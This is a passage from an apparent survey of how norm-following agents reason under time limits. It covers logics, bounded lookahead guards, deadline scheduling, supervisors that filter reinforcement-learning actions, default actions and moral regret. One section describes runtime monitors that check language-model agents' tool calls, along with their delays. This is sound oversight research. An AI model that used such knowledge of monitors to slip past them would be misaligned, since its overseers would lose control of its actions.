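An agent using this logic chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violated norms, assuming the worst about anything it doesn't know. In the emergency vehicle example, suppose that failing to move right has a penalty of 1 and moving right when a cyclist is there has a penalty of 2. If the car cannot tell whether there is a cyclist, it stays where it is, because moving right could incur the penalty of 2. If there was no cyclist, the car has blocked the emergency vehicle unnecessarily.

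Engesser and Ciabattoni show that the problem becomes simpler if the norms refer to the agent's own beliefs. The designer might write "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist" and "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". These two norms can never conflict, so nobody has to weigh them against each other. But the designer has already made the trade-off by choosing this wording, and the car will block an ambulance whenever it cannot rule out a cyclist, however unlikely one is.

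For norms of this kind, a program can translate the agent's decision into weighted MaxSAT in polynomial time. Each norm adds a condition and a penalty but no new choices for the agent. An agent with three yes-or-no decisions has eight options to compare, whether it has five norms or five hundred. Each additional norm therefore adds much less work than in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, where it multiplies the size of the model.

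Part of this reduction in computation comes from leaving out time. The language has no "always" or "until", so it cannot express most of the cleaning robot's norms or represent how a choice now limits later choices. Checking whether a set of formulas is consistent is still NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic, and an agent with thirty yes-or-no decisions has about a billion options. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented their translation or measured its speed.

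Defeasible logic is restricted enough to avoid such a search. The designer writes if-then rules whose conditions are lists of simple facts, and specifies which rule prevails when two conflict. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a program can compute all the conclusions of the propositional version in time proportional to the total length of the rules.

This logic does not reason by cases. Suppose one rule requires the robot to be quiet if the patient is asleep, and another requires it to be quiet if the patient is not asleep. If the robot doesn't know whether the patient is asleep, neither rule applies, and it can't conclude that it should be quiet. The logic also draws no conclusion when two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them. On the bridge, a robot with unranked rules for and against rescuing the person in the water would very quickly find that neither rule prevails. It would still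 need an instruction for what to do in that case.

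## Fixed time limits, run-time checks and default actions

Defeasible logic is fast because a program can work through the rules without searching. Other designs limit the work done for each decision in different ways. A bounded-time procedure guarantees some answer within a fixed time. Unlike an interruptible algorithm, it doesn't use spare time to improve that answer, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it is acceptable for the agent to miss.

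### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

The agent can limit its work by considering only its next few steps. A robot with five actions has 5³ = 125 possible sequences of three actions. It can run every norm's automaton along each sequence, so eight norms take 1,000 checks and a ninth adds 125, whereas each new norm multiplied the work in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. The number of steps has to stay small, however, because ten steps allow almost ten million sequences.

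Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, worked out what such an agent can prevent. They add a guard, a function that takes the agent's history and its possible next *k* steps and returns the next states the agent may enter. An ideal guard prevents every violation, blocks no harmless moves and always leaves the agent at least one move.

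One of their examples is much like the case of the robot with the squeaky wheel, which must not make a noise on the ward at night. Here, the self-locking fire door on the left opens into a corridor that leads only to the ward, and a lobby on the right leads to a storeroom where the robot can stay. The robot cannot stop or turn back on the way.

| Lookahead | Where the guard detects the violation | Result |
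|---|---|---|
| 1 step | in the corridor | The only move left leads to the ward |
| 2 steps | in the doorway | The door has locked, and the only way on leads to the ward |
| 3 steps | at the junction | The robot turns right |

With a lookahead of one or two steps, the guard allows the left turn and later forbids the robot's only remaining move. A lookahead of *k* steps prevents a violation only if the violation is at most *k* steps away when the agent reaches the last choice that could avoid it.

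For norms such as "never make a noise on the ward", Alechina and colleagues give an alternative to a longer lookahead: an algorithm that works backwards through the map before the robot starts. It marks the ward as forbidden, then keeps marking states from which all moves lead to a marked state until there are none left to mark. Here it marks the corridor and the doorway but not the junction, which has another way out. The robot then only has to check that its next state is unmarked, and this one-step lookahead prevents every violation that an unlimited lookahead could prevent. The number of steps needed to mark the states grows with the number of states times the total number of moves. For 200 states with five moves each, that is 200 times 1,000, or on the order of 200,000 steps.

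The list is only as accurate as the map, so the program has to recompute it if somebody locks another door. The method also assumes that the guard can block any move, but a guard that can keep the robot out of the ward still can't stop a patient from stepping into the corridor.

Norms with "eventually" cause a different problem, because no finite lookahead can reveal a violation. If a robot must eventually return to its dock, the guard can force it to return within a set number of steps, but this also forbids harmless longer delays. Alechina and colleagues prove that, in general, no guard can enforce such a norm without ruling out some compliant behaviour.

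### Scheduling duties that have deadlines

A three-step lookahead is little use for a duty due in an hour. For such duties, *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents a programming language called N-2APL. The programmer writes the agent's plans in advance and states how long each one takes, so the agent only has to decide which plans to carry out and when. Each obligation has a deadline and a sanction for missing it, and each prohibition has a sanction that applies every time the agent violates it. The agent ranks its duties by how important it is to avoid each sanction, and ranks its own goals on the same scale.

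Some plans, such as having lunch and taking a train, can run at the same time. Others, such as reviewing a paper, need the agent's undivided attention, and the agent schedules these as follows:

1. Take the plans in order of priority, starting with the highest.
2. Insert each plan into the schedule in order of deadline.
3. Keep the plan if everything in the schedule still finishes on time and the plan violates no prohibition of higher priority. Otherwise, drop it.

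Suppose a hospital robot has three such plans:

| Plan | Priority | Duration | Due in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver medicine | highest | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | kept, from minute 3 to minute 9 |
| Collect a blood sample | middle | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | kept, from the start to minute 3 |
| Return a wheelchair | lowest | 5 minutes | 12 minutes | dropped, because it would finish at minute 14 |

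The medicine is most important, but the robot collects the sample first because both plans then finish on time. This procedure's running time grows with the square of the number of plans, so a hundred plans take on the order of 10,000 steps.

The result is not always the best set of plans. Suppose three duties have equal priority and are all due in ten minutes. One takes ten minutes and the others take five each. If the agent considers the long one first, it fulfils only that duty, although it could have fulfilled the other two. Alechina, Dastani and Logan accept this because finding the best set is NP-complete. With numerical priorities, even a single shared deadline makes the problem equivalent to the knapsack problem of filling a limited space with the most valuable items. If no two duties have the same rank, considering them in order of priority gives the lexicographically best set.

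Small additions to the language can make the scheduling intractable again. One is a prohibition that ends at a set time, such as "no noise before six in the morning". The agent may then be able to fulfil a duty without breaking the prohibition by waiting, so it has to compare many possible orders and starting times.

The schedule also depends on fixed, known durations. If a slow lift adds two minutes to collecting the sample, both the sample and the medicine will be late. The agent assumes its own thinking takes practically no time, which is reasonable for plans that last minutes but not for a car about to hit someone. Ranking duties by their sanctions gives a morally sensible order only if the sanctions match what is at stake for other people. A hospital might, for example, penalize late paperwork but not leaving a frightened patient alone.

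### Checking each action before the agent takes it

Designers can also leave the agent's decision-making as it is and add a check on each action it proposes. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes this for a rescue robot that searches buildings in a team. In some teams, the robot must report that it has searched a room before it goes to the next. The designers can't build this norm in permanently, because the next team may have different rules.

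Their mechanism blocks actions that the norms forbid and can trigger actions that the norms require, even if the robot would not have chosen them. It translates each norm into rules about the present and the next step. For example, once the robot has searched a room, it must not leave, and it must either report or enter a "waiting" state, in which the same requirements apply to the next step. This way, the mechanism only has to reason about one step at a time. However, each either-or requirement can double the number of combinations to consider, so ten of them can produce 1,024 combinations.

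If every possible action would violate a norm, the robot halts. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that the robot never takes a step that violates its norms, but they point out that an agent that did nothing would also pass this test. They therefore define a stronger kind of compliance, which also requires the agent not to halt when norms conflict, but their mechanism does not guarantee it. If the robot's radio fails, for example, it cannot report and so can never move to another room, even if someone there needs help. They leave the choice of which norm to break to future work.

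*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, presents a supervisor for an agent that has already learned a policy by trial and error. At every step, the supervisor receives the current situation and a list of possible actions, and uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to remove the actions that break a norm. The agent then uses its learned policy to pick the best remaining action.

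If no action is left, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It adds each action in turn to the theory as if it were obligatory, and calculates

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated.

It passes the highest-scoring actions to the policy, which breaks any ties. This always gives an answer, but every rule counts equally, so the result depends on how the designer divided up the rules. The same was true when the robot on the bridge counted its norms.

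The researchers tested the supervisor in the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where the player collects food in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts for extra points. Their "vegan" version forbids eating ghosts. In Neufeld and colleagues' 2022 article, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate about 1.7 per game without the supervisor and 0.04 with it, across 1,000 games each. It won about 91 per cent of its games either way. An earlier 100-game test of this kind of agent had shown no violations.

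On a laptop, the check took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most. Finding the lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds on average and 114 at most. The agent therefore needed far more time on average when it could not comply with its norms, which is when a deadline matters most. The rule set was small, rarely exceeding 50 rules, and the agent had at most five actions.

The policy had learned the game without the norms, so it could lead the agent into places where the agent could no longer comply. Later work includes the norms in training. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, improves methods for learning from the supervisor's conclusions, partly by counting violations. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) train agents on several norms with a weaker form of lexicographic ranking and report better overall performance in Pac-Man.

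### Rule checks on language-model agents

Agents built on large language models act by calling tools, for example to run a command or change a file. Developers can put a check between the proposed call and its execution, and several groups have measured the delay this adds.

*AgentSpec* (2025) lets developers write rules that state when to check an action, which conditions to test and what to do about a violation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) evaluates rules on the same machine as the agent to avoid network delay. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines quick checks of where an action came from with a language model that judges some cases. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a language model to translate written instructions into formal rules and a logical solver to check the agent's actions against them. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a language model reviews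 every step and decides whether to execute it, ask a person or refuse.

| System | What it does | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* | evaluates rules | under 10 microseconds per decision |
| *AgentSpec* | tests the conditions of rules | 1.11 milliseconds for embodied agents, 2.83 for agents that run code |
| *Agent-Sentry* | quick checks | under 10 milliseconds per run |
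| *Agent-Sentry* | judgment by a language model | 1.2 seconds per call |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | review by a language model | 1.57 seconds per step |
| *VIGIL* | translation and solver | 4.38 seconds per run |

The groups used different computers and tasks, so only large differences between their reported times are meaningful. Checking explicit rules takes microseconds or milliseconds, while consulting a language model takes seconds. In VIGIL, the translation accounts for 92.5 per cent of the delay, but developers can do it once and store the result, which leaves a check of less than a second.

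*SARC* (2026) argues against checks that ask another language model whether an action is acceptable. Such checks can double the time per step, and they bring back the unpredictability they were supposed to limit. When applying a norm requires understanding language, the paper recommends distilling that judgment into a fixed rule or classifier in advance. This makes the check faster, but the classifier may fail on cases its developers did not foresee.

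A delay of one or two seconds matters little when an agent edits files. The main agent in the SAFETY SENTRY test took 3.75 seconds per step by itself. Checks can also help the agent complete its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), they blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the agent's working environment and made the task impossible.

A fast check does not guarantee a fast response, however. When AgentSpec finds a violation, it can stop the agent immediately, but it can also ask the user, start another action or have the language model examine its own plan. Asking the user takes as long as the user takes to reply, so an agent with a deadline also needs a default action in case no reply comes in time.

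Gathering the facts also takes resources. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, Criado drops the usual assumption that a monitor can observe everything without using resources, and presents a monitor that selects which resources to use for checking compliance.

### Average times and guaranteed times

Whether a check is fast enough depends on how long the agent has. Suppose a driverless van is travelling at 80 km/h, or about 22 metres per second, and detects a person lying on the road 60 metres ahead. If it brakes hard, slowing by 6 metres per second every second, it needs about 41 metres to stop. It can drive the remaining 19 metres before it has to brake, which leaves about 0.85 seconds for the check.

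Even the slowest times measured for the normative supervisor, which total 0.21 seconds, would fit within the time available. A review that takes 1.57 seconds would be too slow, because the van would travel 35 metres during the review and hit the person at about 50 km/h.

An average can hide such cases. Agent-Sentry adds an average of 0.073 seconds per run because it calls its language model for only 3.1 per cent of decisions. But each call takes 1.2 seconds on average, so a check with these times would typically miss the van's deadline whenever it called the model, or in about one decision in thirty. These are presumably the decisions that the quick checks could not settle, and they may well include the difficult ones.

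The longest time measured in a test isn't a guarantee either, because the next case may take longer. Neufeld and colleagues also proved that their supervisor finds the lesser evil in polynomial time. To turn this into a limit in milliseconds, designers would have to cap the number of rules and establish the longest time each step can take on the van's computer, including interruptions by other programs.

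Designers can guarantee a response time without such a proof by adding a separate timer. The timer starts with each decision and triggers a default action when time runs out, whatever the reasoning program is doing. The worst-case response time then depends only on the timer and the default action. Reasoning speed still matters because it determines how often the agent uses the default.

### Choosing the default action

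Braking seems an obvious default action for a vehicle. On an empty road, the van stops within 41 metres and breaks only a minor norm by arriving late.

In a tunnel, the same action can be dangerous. Suppose a lorry is following 30 metres behind the van at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. The lorry needs 83 metres to stop and has only 71, so it hits the van at nearly 40 km/h. If the van slows by only 2 metres per second every second, the lorry can stop in time. But a stationary van still blocks the tunnel, which may trap people if there is a fire. If the road ahead is clear, the van would do better to slow down gently and drive out.

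| Default action | Empty road | Tunnel, lorry close behind | Same tunnel, person on the road 60 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | The van is late | The lorry hits the van | The van can stop before the person, but the lorry hits it |
| Slow down gently and drive on | The van is late | The van is late | The van hits the person |

Neither action is a good default in every situation. In the last column, braking hard isn't safe either, since the lorry might push the van into the person, but it at least gives the person a chance. Designers can make the default conditional, so that the van brakes hard if something is in the lane and otherwise slows down gently and drives to the next safe stopping place. The van must be able to check this condition almost instantly, and if it mistakes a shadow for a person, it will brake hard in front of the lorry for no reason.

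The choice of default also affects the deadline, because a gentler default has to begin earlier and leaves less time for reasoning. With gentle braking, the van needs 123 metres to stop, so when it detects the person at 60 metres, it is already too late to stop that way.

Doing nothing is no safer as a general rule. People die in both the trolley case and the bridge case if the agent does nothing. In Pac-Man, standing still can also break a prohibition on eating ghosts. If Pac-Man is in a narrow passage with an edible ghost on either side, he may eat one whether he moves or stays, because the ghosts move too.

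The van may have no time to compare defaults in an emergency, so it should choose one beforehand and update it as its surroundings change. As it approaches a tunnel, it can change its default from braking hard to driving through. It can also check whether it will have an acceptable default at every point inside. If a queue is blocking the exit, it may not have one, and it should wait outside. This check extends norm enforcement's list of forbidden states to include places where the agent would have no acceptable default if it ran out of time.

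Neufeld and colleagues tried something similar by forbidding Pac-Man to enter dangerous places. Ghosts become edible only after he eats a power pellet, so one set of rules kept him away from the pellets. He then ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but he won only 13.9 per cent of those games. Sometimes the supervisor removed the policy's preferred move and the next best was to stop, and in some cases he stayed still until a ghost ate him. When the researchers declared whole regions around the pellets dangerous, he could no longer reach all the food and lost every game.

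## What is lost by stopping early, and whether it can be justified

An agent that meets its deadline by cutting its search short, leaving out norms or falling back on a default action will sometimes act worse than it would have with more time. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) calls this loss moral regret and defines it as the moral value of the best available course of action minus that of the one the agent chose. The best course is the one an imaginary agent with unlimited time and memory would choose.

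They represent a moral situation as a network. Each point is a person or other being whose welfare matters, and each link shows that one of them can affect another. A welfare function U gives a number to the state of the network at each step, and the value of an action is the discounted sum of these numbers:

M(a) = Σ γᵗ · U(s(t)), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

An agent with limited resources can save work by reducing breadth, the number of points and links it distinguishes. It does this by treating several people as one group. It can also reduce depth, the number of steps it looks ahead. The paper's simplest model of the work involved is

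cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where b is the breadth, H is the depth, α and β are positive constants, and p is at least 1. Under a fixed budget, more breadth means less depth. If p is 1 and looking ahead accounts for most of the cost, an agent that doubles its breadth can look only half as far ahead. The model leaves out the work of comparing different courses of action, which can grow exponentially, so the trade-off may be harsher in practice.

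### Two steps of lookahead or ten

The example in *Bounded Morality* has five users of an online platform: two extremists, two moderates, and a connector who links the two groups. Polarisation starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. The platform can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. A sanction immediately lowers a user's polarisation to 0.2 and cuts their influence on others to a tenth. But it also causes resentment, which pushes the user's polarisation back up and fades by 5 per cent per step. The welfare function penalises polarisation and, less heavily, disagreement between linked users. The discount factor is 0.9.

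These are the resulting values, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Depth | No sanctions | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| unlimited | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner with a depth of 2 sanctions the connector too, while a planner with a depth of 10 leaves the connector alone, which is also the best choice in the long run. The short horizon therefore causes a moral regret of about 0.322, the difference between the last two values in the bottom row before rounding. Sanctioning only the extremists improves on doing nothing by 0.714, and the harsher sanction achieves just over half of that improvement. (The published totals for depth 2 cover two moments, although the paper's formula would include a third. The choice is the same either way.)

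With these parameters, the harsher sanction ranks higher at every lookahead depth up to six, and the order reverses at seven, so regret doesn't fall gradually as lookahead increases. A planner that looked six steps ahead instead of two would do about three times the work and still wrongly choose the harsher sanction.

Kanwal and colleagues attribute the reversal to resentment that spreads slowly from the connector through the whole network. Their equations contain another effect that does more harm early on. The connector, who has contact with the moderates, supplies five sixths of the influence on each extremist under the milder sanction but only a third under the harsher one, where the extremists mostly reinforce each other. After six steps, the extremists' polarisation is about 0.57 under the harsher sanction and 0.31 under the milder one, while the moderates are still less polarised under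 the harsher sanction.

Too little breadth can lead to the same mistake. If the planner puts the extremists and the connector in one group, it has to treat all three alike, so sanctioning only the extremists is no longer an option at any depth. An invented budget shows how the two limits interact. Let α, β and p all be 1, let the planner afford a total cost of 40, and ignore links within a group:

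| What the planner distinguishes | Breadth | Greatest depth | Whom it sanctions | Moral regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five users, six links | 11 | 2 | extremists and connector | 0.322 |
| Extremists, connector and moderates, two links | 5 | 7 | extremists only | 0 |
| Moderates and everyone else, one link | 3 | 12 | extremists and connector | 0.322 |

The planner with the most detailed model does no better than the one with the crudest. The best model groups together people whom the planner should treat alike anyway, but a designer must identify these people before the planner has solved the problem.

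The figure of 0.322 depends on a network, parameters and a moral standard that the researchers chose, not on measurements of a real platform, and a different choice can reverse the result. If sanctions caused no resentment, for example, the harsher sanction would be best at every depth. The welfare function also ignores whether the connector has done anything to deserve a sanction. A norm against sanctioning anyone except extremists would have given the better answer with no lookahead. The example shows only that an agent with the right values and a correct model of the world can still choose wrongly because it stops too early.

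For an agent with explicit norms, violation cost can replace the welfare function. Moral regret then includes both the gap between the agent's plan and the best plan in its own model, and the mistakes the agent makes by leaving out norms, people or later events.

### What a single number hides

Two agents can have the same average regret and treat people very differently.

The order in which an agent considers its options can cause such a difference. Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean, among other things, taking the first option that meets a set standard, as Gigerenzer notes in *Moral Satisficing* (2010). Suppose a hospital robot falls behind every evening and has to delay medicine by an hour for one of twenty patients. Any stable patient is acceptable. If the robot checks the rooms in numerical order, the patient in room 1 may wait every evening and the patient in room 20 never. The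 violation cost is the same whoever waits, so the robot's regret is zero. Starting at a random room would spread the delays more evenly and take almost no extra time, but patients could no longer predict when their medicine would come.

The order in which the robot considers plans can also affect how serious a violation is. If it accepts the first plan with a violation cost of 40 or less and considers the horn first, it sounds the horn near the operating theatre, even though asking the person to move has a violation cost of only 5. An anytime algorithm that keeps the best plan found so far has this problem only if time runs out before it reaches the better plan.

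Different time limits can also lead an agent to treat like cases differently. Suppose the platform's planner looks ten steps ahead on quiet days and two on busy ones. Two connectors who behave identically, in identical networks, then get different treatment because traffic differed. If one case in ten falls on a busy day, the average regret is only about 0.03, but all of it comes from the busy-day cases.

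Whether the difference is unfair depends on where the time limit comes from. A doctor can reasonably treat someone differently in an ambulance and in a clinic, because the emergency is part of that patient's situation. But the load on the platform's computers has nothing to do with the connector. The platform could use the same depth for everyone, but at a uniform depth of two it would sanction all the connectors. It could instead recheck hasty decisions that are reversible later at full depth and lift any sanction that fails the check, although some of the resentment would remain.

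Stopping early also weakens the agent's explanations. The hospital robot can still compare its long detour with any plan a nurse suggests and name the norm that makes one better. But if it stopped searching after two seconds, it can truthfully say only that the detour was the best plan it had found. If it took the first acceptable plan, it can't even say that it looked for a better one.

If an agent stops searching early in a quasi-dilemma and harms someone, it may be false to tell that person "there was no other way." The agent can give a more useful explanation if it records which plans it examined, any limit it had proved on how much better another plan could be, and why it stopped. If it stopped because of a time limit its designers set, the designers have to explain that limit.

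### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before anyone built moral planners. Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Critics objected that nobody can work this out in practice and that trying leads to paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections fail because they do not distinguish an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. A theory can be correct about what makes acts right without being a useful decision procedure.

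Under a deadline, a planner that always finds the best action when it finishes can do worse than a simple rule. Suppose a car faces 1,000 emergencies, and an exact planner finishes in time in only 600 of them. In the other 400, the car carries on as before, which happens to be best in half of them, so the car takes the best action in 800 cases overall. A simple rule for swerving produces the best action in 950 cases, which makes it the better procedure if both are judged by how often the car takes the best action.

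In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) calls views that make this separation indirect utilitarianism. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker argues that consequentialists in general should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. On such views, people can criticise an action and still defend the procedure that led to it. The rule for swerving leads to the wrong action in 50 of the 1,000 emergencies, and someone may be hurt unnecessarily, but the designers may still have been right to install it.

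However, the separation does not identify the right procedure. To compare the rule with the planner, someone had to know the best action in each emergency. For problems too large for an exact method, researchers have to assume that the procedure that did well on small problems will also do well on large ones.

A moral theory that nobody can use also seems to fail at part of its purpose. The philosopher Holly Smith examined this complaint in *Making Morality Work* (2018), mainly for people who have false beliefs or too little information. One response is to reject any theory that people cannot apply. Another is to deny that usability matters to whether a theory is correct. Smith defends a combination of the two, in which the theory keeps its account of right and wrong and adds a ranked set of decision guides for people who cannot apply it directly. On her view, they should use the highest-ranked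 guide they can.

A robot could have a similar list. It would plan with all eight of its norms if it had time, plan with only the three most important if it had less, and take a default action if it had none. If it didn't know its deadline, it would have to start with the default action, then plan with three norms, then with all eight, as an interruptible algorithm does.

### When approximating the best answer is the wrong aim

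Bales's distinction still leaves the best action as the target, however the agent tries to reach it. Gigerenzer, a psychologist, questions the target itself. He uses "satisficing" more broadly than Simon, for any reliance on heuristics. These are simple procedures that ignore some of the information and don't compute an optimum. In a "small world", where the agent knows every option, outcome and probability, it may be possible to prove that an action is best. Most moral decisions are made in a "large world", where surprises can happen. Nobody can maximise there, and a heuristic may lead to better results than trying to imitate maximisation.

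His argument against approximation uses the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. Suppose the best outcome requires several conditions. If one of them cannot be met, fulfilling more of the others does not necessarily bring the outcome closer to the best. Suppose the hospital robot's best plan is to leave a fire door open for a delivery and have a member of staff watch it:

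| Plan | Parts of the best plan it includes | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door and have someone watch it | 2 | 0 |
| Keep the door shut and take the long way round | 0 | 3 |
| Open the door with nobody watching it | 1 | 10 |

If no staff member is free, the robot should give up both parts of the plan, because doing only one is worse than doing neither.

This argument raises a serious concern about planners that add norms one at a time. A planner that has included the norm about punctual delivery but hasn't yet reached the one about unguarded doors will open the door. With even less time, it might have taken a safe default action. The argument is weaker against an anytime algorithm that evaluates complete plans by all the norms, since that algorithm would never choose a plan with a cost of 10 over one with a cost of 3.

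Gigerenzer describes his account as a theory of how people behave, not a claim that heuristics are always good. A heuristic can do better or worse depending on its surroundings. If parents divide their time equally among their children every day, two children will get the same amount over the whole of childhood. With three or more, the middle children get less in total, because the eldest and the youngest each have some years with fewer siblings at home. A rule that is fair each day can therefore be unfair over twenty years, so designers would have to test a robot's rules over similarly long periods.

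Gigerenzer's defence of satisficing also covers only some uses of it. The philosopher Henry Richardson objected that satisficing is not good enough because people can do better. Gigerenzer replies that this wrongly assumes that a process of optimising always leads to a better outcome. His reply works for an agent that is still searching and doesn't know whether a better option exists, but not for one that has already found a better option. Once the hospital robot knows that it can ask the person to move, neither lack of time nor uncertainty gives it a reason to sound the horn.

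### What the people affected would agree to

Contractualism, the view that people should act in ways everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions, offers a different way to justify a quick decision. Working out such an agreement can take a long time, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems choose among several ways of approximating it. A system might follow an existing rule, which stands in for an agreement people have already reached. It might also simulate a negotiation between the people affected, or ask them to hold a real one.

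One of their examples is a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. On New Year's Eve, all the neighbours have agreed to a late party. The police, who don't know this, would reasonably enforce the ban. An AI system that knew about the agreement and understood the ban's purpose could justify an exception.

To choose a method m, the system compares the expected benefit with the cost of using the method:

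maximise E[Δu₁ · Δu₂ · … · Δu_N − C(m)]

Each Δu is what one of the N people gains compared with having no agreement. Multiplying the gains, as the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems, favours agreements that benefit everyone. A slower method is worth using if the increase in the expected product outweighs the extra resources it uses.

A weakness of the formula is that its result can depend on the units. Suppose a rule gives each of two people a gain of 2, for a product of 4. A simulated negotiation raises one gain to 2.5, for a product of 5, but the deduction for extra computing is 1.5. That leaves 3.5, which is less than 4, so the system should follow the rule. If the units were half as large, the gains and the deduction would double. The rule would score 16 and the negotiation 20 − 3 = 17, so the system should negotiate. Levine and colleagues present the formula as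 one possible way to state the problem, and a working system would need a principled way to put benefits and computing on the same scale.

They tested the general idea on four language models with 240 invented cases. In one type of case, an AI agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research partner it can't reach. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule and simulating a negotiation lead to the same answer. In the other 120, which are hard, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects.

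| Instruction to the model | Length of reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Just give a judgment | shortest | reasonable, lower on hard cases |
| Find and apply the relevant rules | short | high on easy cases, low on hard ones |
| Simulate a negotiation | longest | almost perfect |
| Choose a method according to the stakes and how unusual the case is | in between, longer on hard cases | high |

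The instruction to choose a method helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. The researchers used the contractualist ideal to write the answers counted as correct, so it is unsurprising that a model told to simulate a negotiation usually reached them. The scores don't show that those answers were morally right. The models also had no deadline. The experiment measured the length of their reasoning, which is roughly proportional to time and price for commercial models.

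Contractualism is perhaps most useful for testing whether an agent's time limit is itself justified. A pedestrian and a driver would presumably both agree to a car that swerves at once without comparing every alternative. The connector on the platform has much less reason to agree to a lookahead limited to two steps mainly to save the platform computing.

### Objections to "good enough"

Setting a stopping threshold is a moral choice. If the hospital robot accepts any plan with a violation cost of 40 or less, its designers have decided that sounding a horn near an operating theatre is acceptable. Defenders can reply that an exact planner has a threshold too, since it accepts only the best plan, however long that takes to find, and the delay can be just as harmful. Some threshold is therefore unavoidable, but the designers still have to justify theirs, and a single number may be hard to justify.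 They could instead have the robot use all the time it has if its best plan so far endangers someone, as sounding the horn would, and stop early once it finds a plan that causes only a few minutes' delay.

Designers who bought too little computing power can also use limited resources as an excuse. In the invented budget for the platform, the planner that sees three groups needs exactly 40 units to look seven steps ahead. With 39, it looks only six steps ahead and sanctions the connector. The planner has made the best use of its budget, but that doesn't excuse the people who saved the last unit. Kanwal and colleagues write that computational limits help to explain moral failings without excusing them.

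The reply is to judge the computing budget as a separate decision, which somebody made with plenty of time. A driver who left their glasses at home can't use poor eyesight as an excuse for an accident. Designers can estimate how much a faster computer would reduce the agent's mistakes, compare this with its price, and decide not to use the agent if they can't afford enough computing. This places the responsibility correctly, but the comparison is still difficult. The company pays for the computer, while other people often bear the consequences of the mistakes, so the company has a reason to set the budget too low.

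The most difficult objection is that some norms do not allow a "good enough" answer. A prohibition on torture, for example, forbids any amount of it. Stenseke asks whether people would be so quick to give up optimal results if lives were at stake. Levine and colleagues concede that approximation might suit some moral outlooks, such as those based on virtue or religious doctrine, less well than others.

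Absolute prohibitions often take the least time to obey, because an agent can remove forbidden acts before it starts searching and then look for a good-enough plan among those that remain. This works as long as at least one permitted plan remains. In a true conflict between absolute norms, there is no permitted plan, and more time would not help. In a quasi-dilemma, an agent that stops early can break a norm it could have kept if it had searched longer. The efficiency of the search does not justify this to someone who regards the norm as absolute. They can only ask designers to keep such agents out of situations where it could happen.

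### Whether the halting problem rules out moral machines

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) makes the more radical argument that some machines can't be moral agents, because nobody can guarantee that they will reach a decision. The argument is based on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever.

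The argument concerns machines that learn their moral principles from data. Passamonti leaves open how far it applies to machines with rules that people have written, which include most of the agents discussed so far. It has three main steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances and within the required time.
2. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can establish in advance that a machine of this kind will always reach one.
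3. Such a machine therefore cannot count as a moral agent.

His example is a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. It has learned to attack military targets, minimise harm to others and respect international law. Shortly before the strike, civilians gather at the target. The drone begins to reconsider, but its calculation may never end. If it doesn't end, the drone carries out the strike because it has not made a new decision.

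Turing's theorem does not support the second step. It rules out a checker that works for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program stops. The easiest way to make this provable is to build in a limit, such as a timer that triggers a default action. Developers can then know that the drone will respond, even if its learned principles are impossible to understand. Many learned systems already have such a limit. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, and developers can cap the length of a language model's answer.

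Designers can also change what happens when time runs out. In the example, the strike goes ahead unless the drone decides to abort. Designers could instead require the drone to abort whenever its information changes, unless it completes a new decision to strike in time. A calculation that never finished would then not lead to an attack.

The first step is also too strict. Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always decide, even if only to continue. But people also freeze or run out of time, as Chidi does, and they are still moral agents when they do.

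The timer does not answer the part of the argument in which Passamonti requires an agent to decide on the basis of new information. A drone that aborts because its time is up has not itself judged whether the civilians' safety outweighs the danger from the aircraft, because its designers made that judgment beforehand for every case in which it might run out of time. Guaranteeing that the drone will respond doesn't settle whether it has acted morally, which depends on what moral agency requires.

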